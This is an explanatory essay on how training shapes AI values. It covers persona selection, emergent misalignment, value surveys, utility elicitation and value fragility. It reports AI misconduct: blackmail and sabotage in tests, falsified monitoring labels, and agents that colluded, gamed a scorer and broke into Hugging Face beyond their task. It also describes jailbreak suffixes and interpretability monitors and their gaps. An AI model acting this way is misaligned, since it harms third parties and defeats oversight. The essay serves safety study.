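The same thing happens with traits that have nothing to do with morality. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It stated, for example, that the United States had 38 states. A model that had learned to act like the good Terminator of the second film also behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set.

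These results are evidence that human concepts have more than a tenuous influence on a model's behaviour. A human idea of villainy, much of it from fiction, connects bad code with wanting to rule the world. This influence can be harmful. A flaw in a small part of the training data can make a model act like a villain in many other ways, and developers may not notice the flaw.

### When the user asks for the bad code

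Now suppose that the programmer asks for an example of insecure code. A helpful expert, the beginner and the saboteur would all provide one, so the reply is no longer evidence of malice. If their chances of writing insecure code are now 95%, 90% and 95%, two training examples leave the three probabilities at about 95%, 4% and 1%, where they started.

The same happens in real training. When researchers used the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this technique, called inoculation prompting, with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

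The persona selection model also applies to more ordinary training. If a company wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, it could train the assistant to reply that it doesn't know what they are, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the lie would make the Assistant more likely to lie in general, so they recommend the second reply.

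Developers can use inoculation only against bad behaviour they anticipate, because they have to write a prompt that excuses it. If they reward subtly misleading work without realising that it is misleading, the prompt will not identify it as an exception.

### Traces of the character inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has shifted towards a familiar character or learned something new that looks similar. Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated this by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the internal features of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after training that made it misaligned. Several features had become more active. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly, and steering with it could increase or suppress the bad behaviour.

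The same feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This is good evidence that the model already had much of what it needed for its bad behaviour and that the new training drew it out. But the word "persona" is an interpretation, because a feature that responds to villains' lines could represent either a type of person or a nasty way of talking.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions, which they called persona vectors, for several traits, including "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one to a model's activity produced the corresponding behaviour, as with the emotion vectors in Claude. Training data, as well as written instructions or a few examples in the prompt, could raise or lower activity along a persona vector. If prompts and training both work through the same direction, it is reasonable to think that training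 gives the model evidence about a character, just as a prompt does. The researchers also broke the "evil" vector into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were active on pre-training text about those things.

Lu and colleagues (2025) identified a direction inside models that they call the Assistant axis. The Assistant character is at one extreme, close to helpful and professional human characters. Steering a model towards the other extreme makes it seem to forget that it is an AI assistant. The axis already exists in the pre-trained versions of the models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, move the model away from the Assistant's end and make it behave less like the Assistant. A value that belongs to the character may therefore weaken during such conversations.

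Marks and colleagues warn that these findings may make their theory look stronger than it is. Representations that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret than those it acquires later, so researchers would mostly find the reused ones. Other studies did find features that exist only after post-training, many of them connected with refusals or with questions about the model's emotions. Such features made up less than 1% of the total in one study, but even a few could matter a great deal if they controlled when the model drops its usual restraint.

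### Is the character the only source of goals?

Marks and colleagues set out two opposed views, and several in between, on whether an AI system could still surprise researchers who knew everything about the Assistant's goals and beliefs.

In one view, the underlying network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, and the Assistant is a friendly mask. The shoggoth has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Like a human actor, it could use the role for its own ends, but its ends might make no sense to us. In a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, it might stop playing the Assistant.

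In the other picture, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. All the goals belong to the simulated Assistant, and the network has none of its own. Making the system safe would then mostly mean giving the Assistant good intentions.

The operating system view is somewhat more plausible because pre-training already gives the network a flexible way to produce goal-directed behaviour, by modelling people who pursue goals. Post-training trains the network to behave as a helpful and knowledgeable person plausibly could, so the easiest solution is to adapt this existing ability. Marks and colleagues compare this with the way evolution turned the same bones into arms, wings and flippers.

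Goals can arise without a character, though. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random weights, with no human games to imitate and no persona to draw on. The more developers rely on post-training, the more room there is for something similar to happen in a language model. Marks and colleagues thought more post-training might weaken one of their arguments, but they hadn't noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

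In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposes to toss a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the model generally favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while its pre-trained version typically gave both outcomes about equal chances.

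Post-training had therefore affected more than the Assistant's own lines. On the shoggoth picture, the network itself has acquired Claude's preferences. On the operating system picture, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The result is consistent with both pictures. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth picture, because we might expect a creature with plans of its own to do something more purposeful.

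A network might also develop a hidden goal even if there is no scheming agent behind the characters it plays and none of them is dishonest. For example, a network might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so in the second case the system as a whole conceals what it knows even though every character it plays is honest. Marks and colleagues call the switching mechanism a router. They expect a router to be simple and its goals to be fairly predictable from the training.

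The Persona Selection Model leaves open how complete its theory is, and says the theory could plausibly stay as useful as it has been or become much less so. The most direct way to test it is to change the character and see how the AI behaves in situations its training never covered.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic had reason to try this, because its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model worked on its own with software tools. They think the model treated these unfamiliar scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in such stories. In one test, misconduct was considerably more common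 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as you would expect if the model had learned the safe behaviour as part of the character Claude.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly when faced with dilemmas much like those in the tests. This had surprisingly little effect. They then had the model write new transcripts with instructions to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training on the results. The assistant behaved properly in both sets, but explained its values more often in the new one. Finally, they trained the model on the chats in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The rates below are averages over tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts of text are in tokens, the words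 or word fragments that a model processes.

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

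Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and it led to better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that training can make a model act on a value in a new kind of situation. If the model had only memorised the right responses to blackmail scenarios, training it to advise a user about a copyright dispute would not have improved its behaviour in the tests.

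Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations. Their experiments support this, but the experiments changed more than the reasons. In the last step of making the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. So discussing ethics with a user does very little unless the advice has the right content. The rewriting probably improved the reasoning, but it may also have changed the verdicts and the tone. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

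The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, putting an instruction to be ruthless before highly ethical replies during training, and this reduced misconduct further. The result fits the persona selection model, because good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when it follows an instruction to be ruthless than when it doesn't.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that described the decisions and inner lives of admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written about blackmail and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. Further training that rewarded harmless behaviour didn't undo the documents' benefits. But when the researchers asked a model what Claude believes and then what it believes itself, the answers differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5. The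 researchers interpret this gap as a sign that the model hasn't fully taken on the Claude persona. It is also a measurable version of the genie's problem, since the model can describe its developers' intended values more faithfully than it professes them as its own.

### Why good results may not last

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), one of the three researchers behind the persona selection model, gave a much less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

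The two accounts conflict less than they seem. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training on situations like those in the test, generalised badly. Their successes came from a few carefully made datasets, which they tested mainly on small and medium-sized models that were already old by 2026. They said that the methods might become less effective as models grew more capable, and that they wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. Lindsey described experience with newer systems in a wider range of situations.

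That experience includes serious misconduct. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers that sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. These cases show that low rates of blackmail in a set of tests were a poor guide to what else models might do. They don't show how often models misbehave, or that the better training methods had no effect.

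Lindsey's assessment deserves more weight for judging today's systems because it is more recent and draws on real incidents. But it is a general judgment rather than a controlled comparison, and the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues remain better evidence about what training can achieve. A concept that a model knows can come to guide its behaviour well beyond the training examples. Developers can't yet predict how widely a model will apply a particular value, so they have to test for it with each new kind of task.

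Reading what a model writes while it works is also becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team has therefore turned to monitors that inspect a model's internal activity for misaligned intentions that it never states. The persona selection model gives some reason to hope these monitors will work, because an AI playing a deceptive character should use the same internal representations that it uses for deceivers in human writing. But a monitor that looks for those representations could miss the system that switches from Alice to Bob.

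## What values current models show in their choices

Since developers can't yet predict how widely a model will apply a value, researchers also study the values that finished models display. Most use questionnaires and forced choices, which they can repeat thousands of times. A serious security incident in 2026 also gave investigators a record of the actions and written reasoning of about 1,200 AI agents, many of which had no honest way to pass a test.

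### Ten values in a circle

Much of the survey work relies on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together in people, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for the people one knows). Someone who cares a lot about status will often care about success too, but is less likely to prioritise equality. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, while hedonism comes between stimulation and achievement.

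Researchers test for the circle by calculating how strongly each pair of values correlates across many people. They then place the ten values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. Human answers typically produce a rough circle. Researchers can test a model's answers the same way if the answers vary enough.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) simulated people with different values by giving seven models instructions such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", one value at a time. They then gave the models a standard values questionnaire. After they rotated and scaled each model's map of the values to fit the human one, the match scored between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit. Scores were highest on average when the simulated population included a model with no instructions, to represent people without a dominant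 value, who make up as much as 53% of real populations.

The models also linked values to behaviour much as people do. For example, a model chose similar charities when playing someone who valued tradition and when playing someone who valued conformity. Across questionnaires on charity, personality and everyday habits, these links had an average correlation of about 0.59 with the human ones.

This is good evidence that models know how human values relate to each other. It is much weaker evidence of what the models themselves value, because a model that can play both a ruthless executive and a devoted nurse on request need not resemble either. Schwartz's theory and questionnaires are also widely published, so the models may partly be repeating the theory.

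### Sorting 140 statements

Without a role to play, models look less human, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each end column held only eight statements, so people couldn't give everything top priority. Their answers fell into three viewpoints. The most common, shared by 22 people, centred on protecting others out of empathy. Eight people put more weight on civic decency, and five on liberty and accountability.

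Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two levels of randomness. The researchers compared how the statements related to one another in the human and model rankings. The best match was 0.37, on a scale from 0 for no correspondence to 1 for a perfect match.

The comparison is limited because the human structure reflects how people with different outlooks disagree, while each model's structure reflects how its own ranking changes between runs, which may be mostly noise. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no structure to compare.

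A simpler check avoids this problem by comparing a model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it fits best. The median correlation was only 0.14, and the highest was 0.33. This suggests that the models' priorities differ from those of the people in the study, but the task was also more awkward for the models, which had to write out 140 labels in order, while people placed the statements in columns on a screen.

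Rewording the instructions greatly changed the results. GPT-5.1's average rankings under the old and new wording correlated at 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in the other. Rankings that depend so much on wording are weak evidence of any stable values, human or alien.

### A narrow core of values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models have stable values, and that advanced models share a much narrower set of them than people do. They put 150,000 questions, spanning 625 scenarios, to each of 106 models. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using Schwartz's ten values for both.

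The researchers treated each model and each country as a cloud of points in ten dimensions. The squared distance between two clouds combines the gap between their averages and the difference in their spread. The largest distance between any two human groups was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the averages, so the models differed from people mostly in which values they favoured, and much less in how far their answers varied.

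The claim of a narrow core also depends on how much a model's answers vary, and the evidence for that part is weaker. Only 11 of 21 representative models varied less than every national group. The comparison is also between one system answering repeatedly and thousands of people who disagree with each other. One person who took the survey a thousand times would probably vary less than a country too.

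The models also don't all have the same profile. The researchers divided people into five types and matched each model with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the "Dynamic Challenger", who seeks excitement and independence, but Claude Opus 4.6 matched "Conventional Authority". The researchers also describe the models' core both as at the edge of human values and as outside them. The safer conclusion is that many models give similar, somewhat idealised answers that don't match any country's average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training meant to make models stable and controllable tools.

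### What models say and what they do

All of these studies record what models say. Even in their questions about behaviour, Yehudai and colleagues ask a model how it would act. The difference between professed values and conduct is called the value-action gap, and people have it too. Zheng and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2025) on this gap in language models, and accept that their own sorting task can't predict how a model will behave.

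Choices can reveal preferences that a direct question doesn't. Someone who says salary doesn't matter may still take the better-paid job every time. Researchers have applied this idea to models by asking them to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes.

### How choices become utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied 23 models with a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave each model two outcomes at a time, and it had to answer A or B. They asked each question in both orders because a model may favour the first option. A model that always answers A picks each outcome half the time, so it counts as indifferent between them.

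They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of an outcome *x* as a bell curve with average *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

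where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the formula fits the model's answers as well as possible.

If a model's answers were arbitrary, no set of numbers would fit them well. The model might, for example, prefer the parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Utilities also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

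The utilities also had some predictive value when the researchers replaced A-or-B choices with open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is far from perfect consistency, and the models didn't have to act on their answers.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Some of the preferences were troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring one country's people over another's when asked directly.

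The exchange rate comes from a formula. For lives in each country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, *a* is how much the model responds to larger numbers, and *b* is its starting preference for that country. Suppose that *a* is the same for both countries. One life in Japan then has the same utility as *N* lives in the United States when

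*N* = exp((*b* for Japan − *b* for the United States) / *a*)

Dividing by *a* has a large effect on the exchange rate. If the two starting preferences differ by 0.5 and *a* is 1, the rate is about 1.6 to 1. If *a* is 0.2, the same difference gives about 12 to 1. An extreme rate can come from a mild preference between countries in a model that responds only weakly to the number of lives. People often respond weakly to numbers too, and may give about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. GPT-4o's implied trade-off is still objectionable, but it doesn't have to reflect a strong dislike of Americans.

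GPT-4o discounted delayed money roughly as 1 / (1 + *kn*), where *n* is the delay in months and *k* is a constant, so the first month's delay mattered more than the tenth. People tend to discount this way too. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave an AI power through force, but they were also more opposed than smaller models to future changes in their own preferences. The preferences of more capable models were more alike, which fits the shared core that Zhang and colleagues describe.

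### When the task changes

Models' answers to earlier questionnaires often depended on the wording or on the order of the options. The forced choices are less sensitive to these changes, partly because the researchers average over both orders. The utilities remained coherent when Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions, translated them into seven languages or put unrelated text before them.

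Changing the task has a larger effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. Sometimes a model was asked only the question, and sometimes it had to choose while preparing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video blog script. It could reason briefly before answering, but one-letter answers gave similar patterns.

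Across the 50 outcomes, a model that ranked one kind of outcome well above another usually did so in every task, but rankings within a category changed considerably. The median change in the exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, which would turn a ratio of ten lives to one into about four to one or 25 to one. In the formula above, a shift in utility of only about 0.9 times *a* produces a change that large. GPT-4o wasn't among the five models tested, so the results don't show how stable its ratio is, but they are a reason not to treat such a ratio as a fixed fact about a model.

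The researchers found a similar effect when they asked which of two countries had better vibes or was more democratic, among other traits. For 77% of country-trait pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two tasks. Compared with its own average, every model leaned towards richer countries when it was asked the bare question and towards poorer ones when it wrote the video script. The bare question, which most tests use, is therefore not a neutral measure of a model's views.

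It is less clear that the model's own preferences changed. Trhlik and colleagues note that writing a video script made the model speak as the user, and a person writing a script for a client may also choose what suits the client's audience. But a deployed model makes most of its choices during some task, so whether its own preferences changed may not matter much for predicting its behaviour. People's choices also depend on context, so this instability doesn't suggest that the model's mind is unlike a human's.

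### A love of owls hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is much harder to explain in human terms. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. That model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before. The effect also appeared with other animals. In another test, the first model had learned bad behaviour from insecure code, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The second model gave some malicious answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

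The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so the numbers don't contain a message that any good reader could decode. Some simple mathematics shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that two networks begin with the same weights, and that training changes the first network's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output for some input then changes by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the second network learns to copy that output, its weights change by about *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

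Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*|*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. Copying the first network on any subject will therefore tend to pull the second towards whatever the first has learned, including things unrelated to that subject. With different starting weights, the two networks have different *J* matrices and the argument no longer applies.

The trait that passes between the models, a love of owls, is common among people, but people don't acquire it by copying out numbers. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the persona selection model, in which training data works as evidence about the Assistant's character, because a list of numbers gives a human reader no such evidence. It also means that developers can't rule out a bad trait by reading the training data when another copy of the same model wrote it.

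### Nonsense strings and failures of skill

Some strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found such strings by using open models' weights to search for text that made a reply more likely to begin with agreement. A reply that begins this way will most probably go on to help. Garbled text would not persuade an ordinary person to help a poisoner.

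Marks and colleagues think the string disrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant and doesn't reveal any strange motive. They compare it to getting an author drunk, which changes how a character in the story behaves. They explain many odd mistakes similarly, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself.

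Marks and colleagues distinguish failures of skill from hidden motives by imagining a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right temperature, but in both cases is still trying to write the character. An author who used the numbers to send a coded message would have a hidden motive. Marks and colleagues think that the typical blunders of AI assistants come from the network's limited knowledge or ability. This is convincing for arithmetic, where a wrong answer can be explained without a motive.

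If a nonsense string can disrupt the process by which a model refuses, the value behind the refusal stops guiding the model in that situation, whether or not another motive replaces it. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith suggests that an AI's motives might still be good enough in the way that image models are. Those models misread some doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses. This standard is reasonable for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can search for inputs that make the model fail.

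Models' written reasoning can also seem alien. Carlsmith found examples of it creepy in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, but he says that how to interpret such text is an open question. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a model treats this reasoning as something the Assistant says or as rough work towards an answer. If it is rough work, their theory gives no reason to expect it to stay readable.

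### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The most detailed independent account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

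Each agent had to break into a test program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The task was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs because the flaw couldn't be used in this way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, largely to find out how the scorer worked.

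OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents expected. METR concludes that they could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
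| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computer systems or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged that about 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other attempts. METR's researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, some of which were copies of itself. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but METR's own reading of the messages and transcripts also suggests that the scorer was the agents' main concern.

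The incident is a clear example of the value-action gap. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered reporting the activity to people outside the group, and none reported it.

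The agents' scruples did sometimes change details of what they did. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. It dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. The agent that objected had found the login details that the others used against Hugging Face. A questionnaire would probably have shown that both agents disapproved of deception, but it probably wouldn't have predicted that they would apply this rule to an email and ignore it for a break-in.

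### Recognisable goals, unusual persistence

In 2025, Carlsmith observed that AI systems misbehave mostly for recognisable goals, such as finishing a task. He allowed that some misbehaviour might also come from a drive towards power or survival that began as a means to other ends. He warned that this pattern could change fast.

The Hugging Face incident mostly supports his observation. Like the agents, a student with an impossible exam question might want to know how the examiner marks the papers. METR found no sign that the agents wanted something as strange as paperclips, and the agents' written reasoning didn't suggest that they mainly wanted to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI. METR also scanned for attempts to deceive people and found only rare and fairly weak cases, although the agents often tried to get round automated checks.

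Written reasoning doesn't reveal every cause of behaviour, though. Claude's reasoning stayed calm in the experiments where steering the model towards desperation made it cheat. METR also didn't investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so it can't explain why they gave so much weight to a passing score.

The goal had also changed. Users usually want the task finished too, but these agents had often concluded that they couldn't finish it, and they worked for days to make it look as if they had. People also cheat in exams, but hardly any would break into another company to study the marking scheme. We can recognise a system's goal and still know little about how far it will go to reach it, and in this case how far the agents went mattered more than whether their goal was familiar.

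Many of the agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One that had promised to do this hesitated, writing that its gut said not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. Its language and its wish to keep a promise to its group are very human. But most of the group were copies of the same model, and METR suggests that this may be why they understood messages that seemed too short to make sense to anyone else. A researcher who spoke to METR pointed out that the agents' training had rewarded cooperation with other agents in certain cases. If that explains the sacrifices, a value that developers had encouraged for ordinary teamwork helped to sustain the attack.

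## Whether values that are nearly human are safe to optimise

An AI more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face could pursue a recognisable goal much further than they did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would be fatal even if some of its drives had grown out of human ones. Whether they are right depends largely on how bad a world fully optimised for slightly wrong values would be, and on whether a safe AI has to aim for such a world.

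### The book's argument and a more general one

Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument in four steps:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world such an AI wants most is one that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could get that world, because it could take over and then optimise hard for its values.
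4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

To optimise for a value is to search for the outcome that scores highest on it.

Experiments on how training shapes motives give mixed evidence for the first step. But in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith finds a more general argument behind the book's, in which the AI's drives only have to be "not exactly right" rather than strange. This makes the first step almost certain, since hardly anyone expects training to be perfect. It also makes the second step much harder to defend, because that step now has to hold for AIs whose drives are almost right as well as for alien minds.

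*Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the book's website, says that an AI's preferences will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and that even a slight difference would lead it to prefer a world without people. Yudkowsky has also said that the book doesn't rely heavily on AIs whose values narrowly miss human ones, because current technology is too crude to produce them. He expects an AI to get parts of human values roughly right in training, but he thinks the outcomes that score highest on those parts are far from anything its developers had in mind.

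### Comfort and freedom

Value fragility is the claim that optimising hard for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless world. Yudkowsky defended it in 2009 by imagining human values with one part missing. Without boredom, people might spend eternity replaying a single perfect experience. Without a wish for contact with reality, they might live inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If the values left out consciousness, the result could be a flourishing civilisation that nobody experiences.

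In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reports an objection from Katja Grace, an AI researcher, that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Each leaves out a whole value, but an AI might instead keep every human value and weigh them a little differently. Much can depend on the details, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose people care about two things, comfort and freedom, and there are 100 units of resources to divide between them. If comfort gets *x* units and freedom gets *y*, the result is worth √(*x* · *y*) to people, so neither is worth anything without the other. An even split is best, and is worth √(50 × 50) = 50. The table shows what happens when an AI with different values divides the resources.

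| What the AI maximises | Comfort | Freedom | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* + 0.9√*y* | 55.2 | 44.8 | 49.7 |
| √*x* + 0.5√*y* | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| *x* + 0.9*y* | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last AIs both give freedom a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. For the first, each extra unit of comfort or freedom adds less value than the one before. With *x* units of comfort and *y* units of freedom, comfort adds value at a rate of 1/(2√*x*) and freedom at a rate of 0.9/(2√*y*). The AI moves units from one to the other until the two rates are equal, which happens when *y* = 0.81*x*. For the last AI, another unit of comfort always adds 1 and another unit of freedom always adds 0.9, so it moves units from freedom to comfort until no freedom is left.

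The shape of the error therefore matters as much as its size. The middle AI undervalues freedom five times as much as the last one, yet leaves people with most of what they had. An AI that maximised *x* + *y* would have exactly the right weights and still be dangerous, because it would be indifferent between an even split and no freedom at all.

The last AI isn't hostile to freedom. It scores an even split at 95 and its favourite outcome at 100, so people lose everything for a gain of about 5%.

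How hard the AI optimises also matters. If it could move only 10 units away from an even split, people would still have 49. A completely random split would give them about 39 on average, and a random choice from the tenth of splits that the AI ranks highest would give them about 20. Only its top choice would give them zero. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, AI systems that choose at random among their better options in this way. They give up some performance to avoid the extremes.

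Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If we halve the last AI's scores to put them on the human scale, they stay within 3 points of the human scores for every split between 40:60 and 60:40. When all the resources go to comfort, the halved score is 50 points too high. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, a version of the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. A powerful optimiser pushes towards extreme cases, where two sets of values can diverge even if they agree closely in familiar ones.

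### Proofs of fragility, and their limits

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about AIs that care about everything people care about but make different trade-offs. The result depends on the frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of one valued thing without giving up some of another. If the frontier includes an outcome people would find terrible, some set of values of this kind leads to it under unlimited optimisation, but if every outcome on the frontier is tolerable, no such values lead to a terrible one.

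In the example, every split that uses all 100 units is on the frontier, including the two worthless splits that put all the units into one thing. The theorem assumes that more of one thing always makes people better off, which fails in the example only where there is none of the other. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and the customers' satisfaction. Some ways of balancing the two would lead it to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction.

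They also considered AIs whose values are right nearly everywhere. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It rates three of them exactly as people do but gives its highest rating to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and one wrong rating could still cause a collision. For worlds that vary continuously, the researchers prove that no limit on the frequency and typical size of errors rules out catastrophe, because an AI could share human values except in a very small range of outcomes around the worst one, where it gives its highest rating.

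These proofs show that disastrous near misses exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the likelihood, they would need to know which values training tends to produce. Assuming a general preference for simple values isn't enough, because changing the measure of simplicity can make the estimated chance of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low.

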